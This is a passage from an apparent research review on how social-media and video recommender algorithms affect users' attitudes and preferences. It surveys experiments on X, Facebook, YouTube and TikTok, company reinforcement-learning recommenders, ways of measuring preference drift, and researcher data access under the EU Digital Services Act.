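These two experiments also hint at how effects build up. If the one-week effect on X had repeated every week, people's feelings would have moved by more than 50 degrees in six months, but Stray and colleagues found a change no larger than the one after a week. The comparison is rough because their rankings were different and worked only on desktop computers, but it fits better with attitudes that shift quickly and then level off than with attitudes that keep moving at a constant rate.

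*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological feed in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved attitudes to policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

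The second result matches earlier work with Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, or reduced posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarisation.

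| Experiment | Participants | Length of treatment | Effect on attitudes | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube-like site | 8,883 | About 23 minutes | Mostly none detected | Videos chosen, viewing time |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 1,256 | One week | 2 to 2.5 degrees | Likes, reposts, time spent |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 4,965 | Seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none when switched off | Use of X, accounts followed |
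| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | 9,386 | Up to six months | 0.027 standard deviations | Time spent, posts, likes, shares |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | About 23,000 and 21,000 | Three months | None detected | Time spent, engagement |

### Changes that persist without a change of taste

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off has no effect because people have started following accounts it showed them, and they keep following those accounts afterwards. To test this, the researchers compared participants' chronological feeds. The feeds of people whom the experiment had switched to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

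The list of followed accounts therefore stores some of the algorithm's influence. That does not show that anyone's taste changed, since people may have discovered accounts they would always have liked. The people who began on the chronological feed had also chosen it over X's default, so the asymmetry could reflect differences between the groups. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded traits did not explain it, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

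The recommender can also prolong the effects of a temporary intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this, and users' engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The mix of categories in their feeds had also changed, which helps to distinguish the recommender's learning from a lasting effect of the campaign's message.

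Someone who fitted a drift rule to either platform's engagement log could mistake these effects for changes in users' preferences. Most of the simulations have no list of followed accounts, so influence can persist only in the user's preferences or the recommender's estimates.

### Whether the recommender or the user drives consumption

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what real people watched with what they would have watched by following YouTube's recommendations. For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One picked the top video in the sidebar, another picked a random video from the sidebar, and the third picked a random video from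 the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that consumption mostly reflects people's own preferences, and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect.

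That conclusion depends on what counts as a preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define it as the difference between the real person's viewing and the bot's. But the real person was also getting YouTube's recommendations while she built up her viewing history. If they had changed her taste, the method would count that change as her own preference. Bots also cannot be persuaded, so the experiment shows where recommendations lead from a given history, but not how a person came to have that history.

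The researchers also had bots watch far-right videos and then switch to the viewing history of someone with moderate tastes. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, while a few remained on the homepage even after 90. YouTube's recommender therefore adapts fairly quickly when a user starts watching different videos, which limits how long an early mistake about her can last. This does not help a user whose own taste has shifted, because she would keep choosing the same kind of video.

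Audits of other platforms have found recommendations that favour one political side. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X, compared with 14.6 per cent of the chronological feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic feeds and 26.7 per cent of the chronological ones. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican lean in the videos that TikTok recommended to bots. The study checked whether popularity could explain the lean by calculating what the bots would have seen if recommendations had depended only on measures such as views, likes and follower numbers. Such audits describe what a platform shows its users, which can differ between platforms and change when a company alters its algorithm.

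Liu and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of the recommender's influence with that of people's own leanings. Slanting the list changed the share of liberal videos people chose by 6 to 12 percentage points. People's own leanings had a smaller effect, since liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random. But participants had only four options at a time and could not search for others, which gave the recommender more control than it has on YouTube.

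On shopping sites, counting clicks on recommendations exaggerates the recommender's role. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) notes that, by this measure, recommenders account for roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. But someone who buys winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. Simulations that leave out such searches exaggerate the recommender's role further.

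### Over what period platforms train

Company papers show that some deployed recommenders do learn from delayed rewards, over periods that range from hours to months:

- Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a YouTube recommender by reinforcement learning on rewards summed over 4 to 10 hours.
- The SlateQ test on YouTube's home page used a horizon of days, but the paper does not give the number.
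- Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, rewarded a recommender for bringing users back sooner, and report that the video app Kuaishou had fully deployed it.
- Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender at Spotify that aims to improve listening over months. They also call training on short-term measures the pervasive practice in the industry.

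These papers support the assumption that some recommenders are trained over long horizons, but not that all are. The code that X published in 2023, for example, ranks posts mainly by a weighted sum of the responses it predicts, such as likes and replies. Even where a company uses reinforcement learning, it may control only part of the system. The YouTube recommender of Chen and colleagues proposed candidate videos, and a separate model ranked them.

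A period of hours can still contain many recommendations. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, polarising a strongly left-wing user becomes worthwhile over fourteen later posts, which might take a few minutes on a short-video app. If the drift were 0.1 per cent per post instead of 5.5, the recommender would need about 750 later posts, and a horizon of a few hours would probably be too short. The incentive to polarise therefore depends on both the drift rate and the horizon, and neither is public for most platforms.

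Companies rarely disclose which of their current recommenders use reinforcement learning, how much those recommenders contribute to the final ranking, or whether anyone tests them for induced preference shifts. As in the chocolate and kale environment, rewarding a recommender when users return does not distinguish satisfaction from dependence.

### Slow drift and effects on whole populations

A drift rule can change people greatly over years and still produce almost no effect in an experiment that lasts weeks. Suppose the rate in the two-topic example were 0.01 per item instead of 0.1. The slanted lists in Liu and colleagues' experiment would then change a person's interest by about 0.004, far too little for the experiment to detect. Yet a hundred items in a row about topic A would raise a person's interest in it from 0.55 to 0.84, as much as ten items do at the original rate.

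But a small early effect may also stay small. Suppose a second force pulls the same user back towards 0.55, as in hedonic adaptation, and is nine times as strong as the effect of exposure. The first item about A raises her interest by 0.0045 with or without this force. Her interest eventually approaches 1 with exposure alone, but never passes 0.595 when the second force is added. An experiment that ended after a few items could not distinguish these two cases, so multiplying a short-term effect by the number of weeks in a year is an unreliable way to estimate drift.

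Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 1 per cent of participants moved by half the length of Liu and colleagues' attitude scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.005. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a small, highly susceptible group, and that recruiting enough people to find one may not be feasible.

Even a perfect experiment on individuals would miss some effects on a population. When a few thousand people get a new ranking, creators have no reason to change what they make. If everyone got it, creators would adapt to what it rewards, as they do in Lin and colleagues' model. Users also influence one another. If an algorithm made some users angrier and they wrote angrier posts, the control group would read those posts too, so comparing the groups would understate the effect. Partly for these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect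 their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone. The effect could instead be smaller, for instance if creators learned to imitate the posts that a ranking favours.

### Measuring a drift rate

Randomly varying what users are shown, then having them all choose from the same slate, could distinguish between drift rules. If a platform ran this test for several months, the results could also be used to set the drift rate in a simulation. Repeating the comparison after the feeds had returned to normal would show whether the difference in choices faded.

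Suppose one group sees 100 items about A over a month where the other sees items about B, and then chooses A from the common slate 57 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the other group. In the two-topic rule, replacing an item about B with one about A changes interest by the drift rate. Ignoring any fading, the rate would be 0.02 divided by 100, or 0.0002 per item, which is 500 times smaller than the rate in the original example.

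None of the experiments in the table made this measurement over weeks or months. Liu and colleagues came closest by comparing moderates who had watched one video. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that amounts to the first half of such a test. For five weeks, Netflix showed different groups more of one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, with about a million users in each group. If each user in two such groups then made one choice from the same slate, the comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 percentage points. Netflix ran the experiment, however, to check a model of how recommendations affect what people watch.

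Outside researchers can rarely run a test like this. Browser extensions do not work in people's phone apps, and Barlacchi and colleagues list platform policies and short observation periods among the constraints on online experiments. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act offers another route. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks. National regulators approve the researchers and pass their requests to the platforms.

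The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025, after all the experiments in the table had finished. Researchers may request, for example, records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and A/B test results. The Act also covers access to data that are already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

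Records of what each user was shown would fill a gap in the Amazon purchase histories. But the Act gives researchers access only to data that platforms hold, and does not require platforms to run experiments that researchers design. The closest substitute would be an old A/B test whose groups later returned to the same recommender. Each person's recommendations would still reflect what the recommender had learned during the test, so a researcher would need to compare users' choices from the same set of items to separate the effect of this learning from the users' tastes.
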